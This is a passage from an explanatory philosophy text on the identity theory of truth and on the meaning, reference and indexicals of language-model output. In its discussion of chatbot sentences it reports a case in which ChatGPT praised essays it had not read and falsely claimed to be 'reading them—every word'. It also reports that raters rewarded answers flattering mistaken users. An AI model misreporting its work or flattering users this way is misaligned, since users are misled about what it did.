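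The flaw is that Beall begins with a true proposition, whereas the difficulty is about false ones. That a proposition is identical with at most one fact is no help if the false Sydney proposition is identical with one as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Beall's last answer to repair the definition:

The proposition that p is true if and only if it is a fact that p and that fact is identical to the proposition.

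It is not a fact that Sydney is the capital, so the Sydney proposition fails condition (a), whatever it is an arrangement of. The new definition also works with Cartwright's reply. In the world where Parliament moved, the fact that Canberra is the capital exists, but it is not a fact there that Canberra is the capital, so the Canberra proposition fails condition (a) there, as it should.

But condition (a) now makes (b) unnecessary, because anyone who knows it is a fact that Canberra is the capital can already tell that the proposition is true. The repaired definition is correct, but it couldn't teach anyone what truth is. An analysis of truth would fail for that reason, but Hornsby does not offer one, and Methven thinks that Candlish's question misreads the claim that true thinkables are facts.

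An identity theorist can go further and say that nothing explains why true propositions in general are true. We can still explain many truths one at a time. For example, the fuel, the oxygen and the spark explain why it is true that there was a fire. Candlish considered the view that truth has no general explanation so implausible that hardly anyone except Russell had taken it seriously, and he regarded it as a competitor to the identity theory. The two compete only if the identity theory is supposed to say what truth consists in.

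### Remembering a fact

Other objections start from ordinary sentences. If a true proposition is a fact, we might expect that replacing "the true proposition" with "the fact" would not turn a true sentence into a false one. Suppose Daniel has memorised a list of propositions for a test and has no idea whether they are true. One of them, that this is a leap year, is true.

1. Daniel remembers the true proposition that this is a leap year.
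2. Daniel does not remember the fact that this is a leap year, because he doesn't know that it is one.
3. So the true proposition is not the fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "remembers" is ambiguous here. If the examiner had called it a list of facts, we could say that Daniel remembers the fact that this is a leap year, since he can recite it, even if he doesn't realise that it is a fact. In this sense step 2 is false. In a more demanding sense, someone who remembers a fact knows that it is one, and if we use that sense throughout, step 1 is false. We seldom notice this sense in sentences like step 1 because "true proposition" is a technical phrase, and we would normally just say that Daniel remembers that this is a leap year.

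This is convincing for memory. A woman may remember the lottery winner, who once lived next door to her, without knowing that he won. The reply is harder to apply to another example from the same literature. "The fact that my local baker has shut down is just appalling" is a reasonable complaint, but "The true proposition that my local baker has shut down is just appalling" is a strange one. This example doesn't involve memory, and "appalling" doesn't seem to have two senses.

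The identity theorist can reply that adding "the proposition" also causes problems in sentences where no facts are involved, such as "I insist that it will snow". Anyone who holds the usual view, that such sentences relate people to propositions, already has to explain why the extra words make a difference, and the identity theorist can use the same explanation for the baker. If there is no explanation, that is a problem for the usual view whether or not true propositions are facts.

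### What truth depends on

The proposition that Canberra is the capital seems to be true because Canberra is the capital. The reverse sounds absurd, since Canberra did not become the capital because a proposition was true. This gives the correspondence theorist an argument:

1. The proposition that Canberra is the capital is true because Canberra is the capital.
2. It is not the case that Canberra is the capital because the proposition is true.
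3. So the truth of the proposition depends on the fact, and the fact doesn't depend on the truth of the proposition.
4. Nothing depends on itself in this one-way manner, so the proposition is not the fact.

Trueman (2022), in *Truth without Dependence*, observes that philosophers of almost every school accept that truth depends on the world in this way. Even Hornsby and Dodd have accepted it. They can consistently remain identity theorists if they reject step 4, because in step 3 the proposition's being true depends on the fact, and a proposition is not the same thing as its being true. But they would then have to explain what being true adds to a fact, and identity theorists usually say that it adds nothing. *Truth as Identity* (2023) defends Hornsby and McDowell more boldly, by claiming that the truth-bearer is the truth-maker. A true proposition would then make itself true, which most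 identity theorists think is impossible.

Trueman rejects step 1. He distinguishes two ideas of how truth depends on the world. The first is that every true proposition is true because some particular thing exists. This is awkward for "Unicorns do not exist", which seems to be true because something doesn't exist. The second, which steps 1 and 2 use, is that a proposition is true because things are as they are. Trueman offers a single argument against both ideas.

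Trueman begins with an old theory of perception, on which we never see a tomato directly. We are aware only of sense-data, items in the mind that represent the tomato. Critics objected that sense-data would be like a veil between us and the world. If we had never been directly aware of a tomato, it would be hard to see how we could even think of the sense-data as representing one. Trueman thinks propositions become a similar veil if judging relates us to a proposition and the world's only role is to make the proposition true.

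Suppose Sharon judges that snow is white. She should be able to see that her judgement is answerable to the world, meaning that the world determines whether she is right. But if she accepts the dependence of truth on the world, she thinks her judgement relates her to a proposition. To connect it with the world, she makes a second judgement, that the world makes this proposition true. On her theory, however, the second judgement only relates her to another proposition, so she needs a third to connect that one with the world. However many judgements she adds, none brings her any closer to connecting her first judgement with the world. Trueman borrows Frege's comparison with a man on a treadmill, who keeps falling back to where he was.

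Trueman admits that this argument doesn't refute the dependence of truth on the world, and its force depends on the comparison with sense-data. Sense-data hid the tomato because they were what the perceiver was aware of. Someone who judges that snow is white is thinking about snow. The proposition is what she thinks, not what she thinks about. Given this distinction, Sharon's first judgement is already about snow, and she doesn't need the second one to think about it.

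Trueman's positive view avoids the treadmill by developing Prior's idea that the words after "that" in "Sharon judges that snow is white" are a sentence and do not name an object. On this view, what Sharon judges is a way for things to be, and a true proposition is a way things are, which is what Trueman means by a fact. "The proposition that snow is white is true" is only a longer way of saying "Snow is white". If so, step 1 amounts to the claim that Canberra is the capital because Canberra is the capital, which is absurd.

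We can also reverse this reasoning. Step 1 sounds sensible and "Canberra is the capital because Canberra is the capital" doesn't, so perhaps the two differ in meaning and Trueman's paraphrase is wrong. His best answer is that he rejects the dependence only for propositions, and agrees that judgements, beliefs and sentences depend on the world for their truth. If the teacher judges truly that Canberra is the capital, then Canberra is the capital, but Canberra could have been the capital without anyone judging so. Most of what people call true is something somebody has said or believed, so it would be easy to mistake step 1 for the harmless claim about judgements, beliefs and sentences. Only someone who agrees with Trueman that propositions are not objects can give this explanation.

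### One planet and two propositions

The sentences "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" give rise to another objection:

1. The fact that Hesperus is bright is the fact that Phosphorus is bright, because the same planet has the same property.
2. The proposition that Hesperus is bright is not the proposition that Phosphorus is bright, because someone can believe one without believing the other.
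3. If true propositions are facts, these two true propositions are one fact and so one proposition, which contradicts step 2.

A Fregean identity theorist denies step 1, and a Russellian denies step 2. Gaskin's combined theory draws on both views, because we sometimes count facts finely, as we count thoughts, and sometimes coarsely, as we count states of a planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defends this answer, there are two facts at the level of thoughts and one at the level of Russellian propositions. The contradiction disappears because steps 1 and 2 are about different levels.

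Trueman cannot answer in this way, because on his theory what we believe is itself part of the world. In a 2021 book he counted facts as finely as we count beliefs, which he now thinks was a mistake. One way to count facts this finely is to deny that Hesperus is Phosphorus, or more generally that an identity statement can be both true and informative. Trueman, following Peter Sullivan, regards this solution as idealist. Part of what we mean by calling things independent of our minds is that they have sides we haven't seen and can surprise us, and a world without informative identities would fit our thoughts suspiciously well. In his book he instead gave up Leibniz's Law for objects but kept it for facts, and he no longer sees a good reason to treat them differently.

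He now counts facts coarsely, which leaves him two choices. He could agree with Salmon that anyone who believes that Hesperus is bright also believes that Phosphorus is bright, even if she denies it. Or he could give up Leibniz's Law altogether, and he cites recent logical systems that do so consistently. Salmon's answer is strange, but it is safer than the second choice, which is drastic. Giving up the law would also answer the arguments about possible worlds and Daniel's memory, but if a true proposition can be identical with a fact and still differ from it, it is no longer clear what the identity theory claims.

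Frege had an easier solution. He held that in "She believes that Hesperus is bright", the name "Hesperus" refers to its usual sense and not to the planet. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different senses, so she can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is bright. Trueman argues that an identity theorist loses nothing by giving up Frege's solution, because it fails. To show this, he adapts a 1905 argument of Russell's into a dilemma about whether one sense can present another.

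Suppose one sense can present another. Then we can pick out the sense of "Hesperus" in more than one way, perhaps as the sense of that name and perhaps as Tim's favourite sense. We could give it two names, and someone might not realise that they name the same sense, just as astronomers once didn't realise that two names stood for one planet. Frege's puzzle then arises again, and his solution is not available because Trueman stipulates that these new names never change what they refer to. Now suppose that no sense can present another. In Frege's theory, we can think about something only by means of a sense that presents it, so nobody could think about senses or believe Frege's solution.

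A defender of Frege will probably accept that senses can present senses but deny that the new puzzle matters as much. Someone who thinks Hesperus and Phosphorus are two planets is ignorant of astronomy, and it would be very odd to tell her that she already believes both. Someone confused by two labels for one sense is mistaken about a philosophical theory, and could more easily be wrong about his own beliefs. Trueman thinks that if this reply works for senses, it would have worked for planets too, but the difference between the cases makes that doubtful.

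### Where the world is

Frege's distinction between sense and reference also raises the question of what the world consists of, if facts are true thoughts. Dodd used it in the 1990s to argue that one kind of identity theory is incoherent:

1. If the world consists of facts, then facts have objects and properties, such as Canberra, as parts.
2. Thinkables have senses as parts, such as ways of thinking of Canberra.
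3. A way of thinking of Canberra is not Canberra.
4. So the facts that make up the world are not true thinkables.

McDowell denies step 1. He holds that the world consists of facts and that facts belong with senses. Gaskin's *Notes to The Identity Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records that Dodd withdrew the charge against McDowell in 2008. Gaskin is not sure that Dodd should have, because McDowell also describes facts as perceptible, and it is not clear how anyone could perceive a sense. Dodd also places facts among senses, but holds that the world contains only objects and properties.

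Critics say that on both answers, things and their properties come together only in thought. They say this leads to something like the idealism of Immanuel Kant, who held that the order we find in things comes partly from our minds and that we cannot know what things are like in themselves. On Dodd's answer, the world contains Canberra and the property of being the capital, but Canberra's being the capital is a fact and so belongs with thoughts. Adding the relation of having only gives the world one more item, which is the difficulty about lists and propositions again. Canberra then seems to be a bare object, with no characteristics until someone thinks of it. On McDowell's answer, the world consists of ways of presenting things, but the objects and properties presented seem to lie outside it, still unconnected.

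The charge is weaker against Dodd than it seems. Canberra can be the capital even if its being the capital is not a further item in the world, just as a wall can be white even if its being white is not something in addition to the wall and the paint. Dodd's problem, as Methven pointed out, is that his theory gives correspondence theorists most of what they wanted.

The objection is more serious for McDowell, who replies that senses present things directly, so that what a sense presents is in a way contained in it. Benbaji defends him against Dodd by arguing that the world is a whole made up of conceptual contents, and that if there is no gap between thought and the world, they don't differ in kind. But this mostly restates McDowell's position. Even if senses contain what they present, the things presented, such as the city and its being the capital, are better candidates for being the world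 than the senses are. This is because we expect the world to be the same from every point of view, while McDowell counts Hesperus being bright and Phosphorus being bright as two facts, though they differ only in how people think of the same planet.

The danger of idealism is greater for someone who also claims that all facts are true thinkables, because on her view the world contains nothing beyond thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as one reason to leave that claim out of the definition of the identity theory.

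With his combined theory, Gaskin tries to keep objects and their properties together without relying on thoughts. On this theory, the world consists at least of the true Russellian propositions. The proposition that Canberra is the capital, for example, contains the city and the property of being the capital, already joined. Gaskin argues that anyone who accepts facts among the senses needs something like this anyway, because a sense has to present something, and a whole thought can hardly present a loose collection of objects.

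A drawback of the combined theory is that it requires false Russellian propositions as well as true ones. For example, it implies that Sydney and the property of being the capital form a unit even though Sydney does not have that property, which many philosophers since Russell have found incredible. With the combined theory, one can answer the charge of idealism better than McDowell or Dodd can, but only if one accepts Gaskin's defence of false propositions.

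Trueman avoids the division between sense and reference by identifying the world with all the ways things are. He concedes to Sullivan that this is a separate step, and that identifying true propositions with facts does not by itself close the gap between mind and world. In *Unity Without Truth?*, Dodd (2024) objects that Trueman cannot explain how the parts of a proposition could form a unity without making it true, which is again the problem about false propositions. Trueman's earlier paper suggests the answer that there is no false thing to put together, because to say that the state of affairs in which snow is purple does not obtain is just to say that snow is not purple. Dodd's objection then works only if a way for things to be has parts that need uniting.

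*Ambiguity of the Concept of Fact and the Identity Theory of Truth* (Kim 2025) takes up another of Sullivan's criticisms, that Trueman uses "world" both for the ways things are and for the ways we think they are. Kim argues that this ambiguity comes from a dilemma built into the identity theory, which affects modest versions as well as Trueman's, and that no identity theory is therefore a correct analysis of truth. Hornsby and McDowell never offered an analysis. But they want to show that when someone thinks truly, her thought reaches the world itself, and for that purpose "world" cannot mean planets when we ask what is out there and ways of thinking about planets when we ask what she believes.

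## What a language model's sentences say, and who says them

A sentence must mean something to be true, whether it is true because it matches a fact or because it expresses a thought that is a fact. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot's answers mean anything, including an answer such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" when a user asks for the country's capital. Most people would call that answer true without wondering whether it means anything. Even if these philosophers are wrong, many of a model's sentences contain words like "I" and "current", and we cannot tell whether such a sentence is true until we know who is speaking and when.

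### The argument that the output means nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue from the premises that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models do not have such intentions.

Their support for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, although her words could have expressed a truth about the equipment. Her intention seems to have made what she said false. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing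 him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is not ambiguous in these ways, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would, or about the back of a car, as a British speaker might. Something has to connect her with one set of conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this connection an implicit intention. She can have one without thinking about conventions if, for example, her concept of the flying animal leads her to produce the word "bat".

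They argue that a model has no implicit intentions to communicate. The program first cuts text into tokens based on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. The network would perform the same kind of calculation if the numbers stood for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. They think that if training gives the model any implicit intention, it is to predict tokens.

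The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the calculation. The network then computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for each occurrence of a word, which depends on the words around it. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" one way when the word appears near "tennis" and another way when it appears near "din". They cite evidence that models encode fine distinctions between the senses of a word. So the network has information that distinguishes the two kinds of bat, though one can still deny that this information amounts to an intention.

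If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a language model's output is no more a meaningful sentence or a statement than a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to look like English. Readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. They can still learn from it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer that mentions bats, will think of the animal because no other reading of the word is relevant. The only truth-bearer left is what the reader comes to think. If she reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and comes to think that Canberra is the capital, what she thinks is true, although nothing on the screen expressed it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has produced nothing false.

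### Words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaning requires them. Their evidence comes from human mistakes. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She did not intend to say "rats", but her statement is still meaningful and false, and she loses the point. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message meant to remind his child about a test at four o'clock. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

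In their view, a mark is a token of a particular word because of the process that selected it and the history of the item selected. Psychologists describe a speaker's vocabulary as a network in which activating one item partly activates its neighbours, so a speaker sometimes selects a neighbour by mistake and says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". "Racket" meaning sports equipment and "racket" meaning noise are different words with the same spelling because they have different histories. The first goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the second to a Middle English imitation of a sound. A language model also acquires its items from texts with such histories and selects among them, whereas a wave that leaves letters in the sand does neither. A token of a word has the word's ordinary meaning. A chess program's output is a move in chess for a similar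 reason, even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

On this account, Sita said something false because she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that what she said was false. Their "implicit intention", a connection between a concept and the word it produces, is very close to what Stone and Stojnić call selection. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anything inside a language model is similar enough to this connection.

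Stone and Stojnić also have to explain pronouns without speakers' intentions. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz was reacting to what Phil did, "him" is Phil, and if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley, "him" is Stanley. In each case the relation between the clauses determines the referent. One might reply that the relation is only a clue to what the speaker had in mind, but another example makes this doubtful:

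Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her.

Readers find this sentence wrong, as if the speaker had used "her" for Reagan. If they were only guessing at the speaker's intention, they could take "her" to be Thatcher, which would make sense. (They can if the speaker stresses "her", but the stress changes how the clauses are related.) Their reaction is good evidence that a rule of English determines whom "her" refers to. It is less clear that a rule could supply the comparison in "Malik is quite tall" when nothing earlier in the conversation mentions other children, although Stojnić has argued that similar rules govern context-dependent words in general.

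On this view, the sentence and the proposition it expresses are both still truth-bearers. Stone and Stojnić leave aside the separate question of whether the chatbot has made a statement. They want the sentence to be true or false partly so that people can criticise it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced lavish praise for essays whose text it had not retrieved and, when she became suspicious, the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word." Anyone who calls that sentence false assumes that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that it leads readers to form a false belief, but it is more direct to call the sentence false.

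### Words with a history

A model has never visited Canberra, so one may doubt that its word "Canberra" refers to the city. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this doubt with ideas from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This is false, because Gödel proved it. But it is false about Peano, so Luke referred to him even though he knows almost nothing about him. A chain of people who used the name connects Luke with Peano. Ants whose trail happened to form the same letters would have no such connection.

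Speakers can also use ordinary nouns to refer to things they know little about. In Putnam's example, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech points to an elm and says "This is a beech". She has said something false, so her word still refers to beeches. It does so because of how other speakers have used it, and because she relies on experts to know the difference. A model's training text likewise contains words that people have long used for particular things. If that history can fix what the model's words refer to, as it does for Luke's, then "Canberra" in the model's output refers to Canberra.

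Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. To make membership plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends replies from his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most of us would count him as one of our community. But Izzy wants to get out, and critics think a model has no such wants.

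Kripke held that a speaker must intend to use a name as the people she got it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because she lacks this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since children refer to things without having thought about their linguistic community, and they leave open whether a model could have it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not require an intention. They hold that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of a model's information under that name was the famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This result is absurd, but it follows only if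 the chatbot got the name only from training. It also got the name from the customer's account or message, which is a much closer link to him than training text about the boxer.

A word can refer even if whoever produces it does not, so on this view too, the model's sentence can be true or false even if the model is not a speaker. The view connects the words "Canberra" and "Australia" with a city and a country, which Tarski's rules take for granted. Whether the model also makes a statement depends on whether it is a speaker.

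### Vectors and cities

A word's history lies outside the model, in what people have said and written. That history doesn't settle whether anything inside the model is about Canberra. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar shapes with more unfamiliar shapes, so it seems impossible to learn what the words stand for. He was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for networks that calculate with vectors.

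Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call "grounding". A representation may be connected with something in the world, with the system's own sensory representations, with other words, with a conversational partner's understanding of the same words, or with a store of facts. Only the connection with the world solves the grounding problem. For example, linking the word "football" to a picture of a ball links one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the picture represent a ball. A camera is therefore not enough to ground a model's representations, and they think it isn't necessary either.

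One proposal sets two conditions for a state inside a system to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing through causal relations, and the system's history must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Causal relations alone are too common to be enough. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke for that purpose. A state in a language model can meet the first condition because people write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" because Canberra is the capital. Further training, in which people compare answers, can supply the function. If people prefer accurate answers, and training therefore strengthens a state because it leads to such answers, that state has the function of tracking facts about Australia, somewhat as a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is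 why hearts have survived.

However, the people who compare answers reward more than accuracy. Stone and Stojnić report research in which raters often preferred an answer that convincingly supported a mistaken user to one that disappointed her. To that extent, training selects states that track what the user wants to read, and it can be hard to tell which function a given state has. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a connection with the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

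If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model has a truth-bearer of its own, an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital. That state could have a thought in Frege's sense as its content, much as the pupil's state of believing does, without itself being such a thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language or perform speech acts, so whether there is a statement is again a further question.

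### Using other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that models do not solve the grounding problem but get round it. People have already connected words with the world, and a model exploits the texts they wrote. To make this exact, Floridi and his co-authors compare two ways in which a person with a question can arrive at an answer. She can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or she can type a prompt and interpret what the model outputs. Let h be her situation, including her question and what she already knows. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could get from the texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of propositions that a reader gets from the output. The model's answer is sound if

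P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if every proposition the reader takes from the output is one that the texts would have supported. An output that contains an unsupported proposition is a hallucination.

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a hallucination by this definition because reliable texts do not support it. Since the definition concerns support rather than truth, a model that repeated a mistake found in every reliable text would output a falsehood without hallucinating. A correct guess that no reliable text supported would still be a hallucination.

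For Floridi and colleagues, the truth-bearer is a proposition, understood as a set of possible worlds, which the reader assigns to the output when she interprets it. The sentence on the screen is true or false only through her interpretation, and the model states nothing. This is close to ersatz meaning, except that the proposition counts as what the output says when we assess the model. The view has difficulty with output that nobody reads. Suppose a chatbot's answers go into a file, and a year later an auditor finds "Sydney is the capital of Australia" among them. We would naturally say that she discovered an existing error, not that the sentence became false when she interpreted it. Stone and Stojnić can say this, since they hold that the rules of English gave the sentence its meaning before she read it.

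Disagreement about the Canberra sentence is mostly about what meaning requires, since people mostly agree about how the program works. The quiz contestant's slip and the auditor's file support the view that the sentence is simply true. But this sentence is an easy case, because it contains no word that refers to its speaker.

### The essential indexical

Davidson made truth relative to a speaker and a time. Applied to a sentence that chatbots could easily produce, his treatment gives this rule:

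"I was trained last year" is true as spoken by speaker p at time t if and only if p was trained in the calendar year before the one containing t.

When a human speaks, we know at once who the speaker p is and what the time t is, but neither is obvious with a chatbot. It would be convenient to replace "I" in the chatbot's sentences with a name and "last year" with a date.

The American philosopher John Perry showed in 1979 why we lose something if we replace "I" with a name. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several circuits he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and adjusted his sack only when he came to believe something he could express with "I am making a mess". We cannot explain this change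 by saying he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess, unless we add that he believed he was John Perry, which he would also express with "I". Perry called such a word an essential indexical.

In 1979 David Lewis described two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the gods therefore know every true proposition. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each is ignorant of something that cannot be a set of worlds.

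Lewis therefore used centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with an individual and a time in it, written ⟨w, x, t⟩. The content of "I was trained last year" is then the set of centred worlds in which x was trained in the year before t. Two people who each believe "I am making a mess" believe the same thing in this sense, which explains why both would check their shopping. But this content can be true for one individual or time in a world and false for another, so it lacks the stable truth-value that most philosophers want from a truth-bearer. Perry kept ordinary propositions as what people believe and explained the difference in behaviour by how they believe them.

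In "The Thought", Frege held that each person is presented to himself in a way that he is presented to nobody else, so only he can grasp some of his thoughts about himself. If true thoughts are facts, then there are some facts that only one person can grasp. Frege suggested that when a person wants to tell others something, he must use "I" in a sense that they can grasp too, perhaps "he who is speaking to you at this moment". A chatbot's "I" could have a public sense like this even if there is no thinker to grasp a private one.

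A language model is in some ways like the two gods. Its training text could in principle include every fact about every chatbot and still not settle which of them is producing this answer, or on what day. A developer can supply that information by putting the program's name and today's date before the conversation.

### What "I" refers to

Suppose a developer trained a model in 2025. In 2026 a user asks about its origins, and the model outputs "I was trained last year". If "I" refers to the weights (the numbers that training produced), the sentence is true.

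"I" might instead refer to the running instance, the copy of the program that is computing the reply. If an engineer started that copy last week, it did not exist in 2025, and nobody has trained it since. The sentence then seems false, although one could answer that a copy was trained when its weights were, just as a copy of a novel contains a story written before the copy was printed. The instance is still a poor candidate, because one server can process many conversations at once, and different servers can compute successive replies in the same conversation. If the chatbot outputs "As I mentioned earlier", a different machine may have produced the earlier reply.

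In 2025 David Chalmers discussed what we talk to when we talk to a language model, and favoured something that lasts as long as the conversation over both the model and the hardware. This view fits "As I mentioned earlier" well, but it fits "I was trained last year" less well, because something that began with a conversation this afternoon was not trained last year.

A fourth candidate is the persona, the character with a name and a manner that training and the developer's instructions produce. A company may keep the same persona while it replaces the weights every few months. If the persona first appeared in 2023, then "I was trained last year" is true but leaves out the earlier training, just as a politician who has won every election since 2010 leaves out her earlier wins if she says only that she was elected last year. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026), who ask which of these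 things could be a mind, take seriously both the candidate tied to a conversation and candidates partly defined by a persona.

No single candidate for what "I" refers to makes all the first-person sentences a model is likely to produce true. If "I" refers to the conversation, "I have never discussed this with anyone else" may be true, but it is probably false of the weights. "I am answering thousands of people at the moment" may be true of the weights, but not of the conversation. We could say that "I" changes its reference from one sentence to the next, or choose one candidate and accept that some of the sentences are false.

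The rules that Stone and Stojnić describe do not settle what "I" refers to in a language model's output. A pronoun like "she" refers to whatever the preceding text has made most prominent, so a reader can find its referent from the text. But "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and the text alone does not determine who that is. The user's question may not help either. "I" in an answer normally refers to whatever "you" referred to in the question, but the user may never have thought about what she was addressing.

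"I" and "me" can refer to something that has no intentions. When someone writes "Wash me" with a finger in the dirt on a van, "me" refers to the van because the writer meant readers to take it that way. Similarly, a developer who gives a chatbot a name and a friendly manner means users to treat the persona as the speaker, so the persona seems the best default referent for the chatbot's "I". But a user who asks "When were you trained?" usually wants to know how recent the chatbot's information is, which is a fact about the model's weights.

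Often a sentence's truth doesn't depend on which of these "I" refers to. "I am actually reading them", said of Guinzburg's essays, was false whether "I" meant the weights, the instance, the conversation or the persona, because none of them had read the essays.

### Which day is "current"

Suppose N was prime minister in August 2025, when the model's training ended, and lost office in May 2026. In October 2026 a user asks who the prime minister is, and the model outputs "The current prime minister is N". The sentence is false if "current" refers to the date of the conversation, but true if it refers to the date of training. The date also matters for "I was trained last year". If "last year" is counted from August 2025, it means 2024, and the sentence is false even if "I" refers to the weights.

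People have conventions for interpreting words that are read or heard later. We take "the current prime minister" in an old newspaper to refer to the prime minister on the day of publication. But in "I am not here now" on an answering machine, "now" refers to the time of the call. The message would be false if "now" referred to the time of recording, because the speaker was there then. If the speaker's intention determines which time is meant, then "current" has no determinate reference when a model without intentions produces it, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye would conclude.

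The conversation usually determines which time an answer is about. The user asked in October 2026 who the prime minister was then, so an answer to her question has to be about October 2026. If she had pasted in an article from 2025 and asked for a summary, "the current prime minister" in the summary would refer to the time of the article. The date of training explains why the model's answer is wrong, but it does not change the answer's content. Similarly, Luke had read only a false sentence about Peano, which explains his mistake but does not make his text a truth about Gödel.

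A model's answers can describe the world as it was years before its training data ends. Bowen Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with about 20,000 questions whose correct answers change from year to year. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, had training data up to 2022, but it mostly gave answers that had been correct in earlier years, such as 2019. A likely reason is that people had written more about the earlier years by the time the data was collected. Further training aimed at 2022 improved its performance on that year's answers by up to 62 per cent, so the model already contained some newer information that its answers had not reflected. Newer models that receive the date or search the web can more easily avoid such errors. But we cannot make the old answers true by reading "current" as "when the training data ended", because many were already out of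 date by then.

Floridi and colleagues' definition has a similar gap. An answer that names N as prime minister is sound if the comparison texts end in August 2025, but a hallucination if they include last week's newspapers. The user wanted to know who is prime minister now, so last week's newspapers are the better standard.

### Sentences that nobody asserts

A teacher asks a chatbot for a false sentence about Australia to use in a quiz, and it outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The sentence is false, but nobody has told her that Sydney is the capital. Someone who counts every false sentence a model outputs as an error will count this one, although it is what she asked for.

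Frege wrote that an actor who speaks his lines asserts nothing, and does not lie even when he knows that what he says is false. An assertion on stage, like thunder on stage, is only apparent. The actor's words still express thoughts, because otherwise the audience could not follow the play.

Suppose a user asks for a story, and a detective in it remarks that Parliament sits beside Sydney Harbour. The remark is false as a claim about Australia but may be true as a report of the plot. Lewis suggested in 1978 that when we talk about fiction we often leave out a phrase like "In the story". "In the story, Parliament sits beside Sydney Harbour" can be true even though the shorter sentence inside it is false. The same applies to "I". If a user asks the chatbot to play a Victorian lighthouse keeper and it outputs "I was born in 1840", the sentence is true in the story if the keeper was born then,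 even if none of the four candidates was.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we should understand chatbots in general as playing roles. Even if the helpful assistant is a role, people use its answers very differently from the lighthouse keeper's lines, and this is a reason to count the answers as assertions even if the keeper's lines are not. A user who asks for the capital of Australia will rely on the answer, much as travellers rely on a recorded station announcement even if an actor recorded it. The program produces a story and an answer by the same steps, one token after another, so we can tell them apart only by what the user asked for and how people use the result. Someone who thinks that assertion requires an intention may call the answer a quasi-assertion, or no assertion at all, but "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true either way.

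## Whether a model believes what it states

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" can be true in a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot believes nothing, just as it can be true on a road sign. Whether the chatbot believes it is a separate question. Belief is an attitude to a proposition, and many sentences can express the same proposition, which suggests testing for belief by changing the wording. A pupil who believes this proposition should also accept "Australia's capital is Canberra" and, if she reads French, "Canberra est la capitale de l'Australie". If she accepted only the exact words she was taught, we would say that she had memorised a sentence rather than come to believe the proposition.

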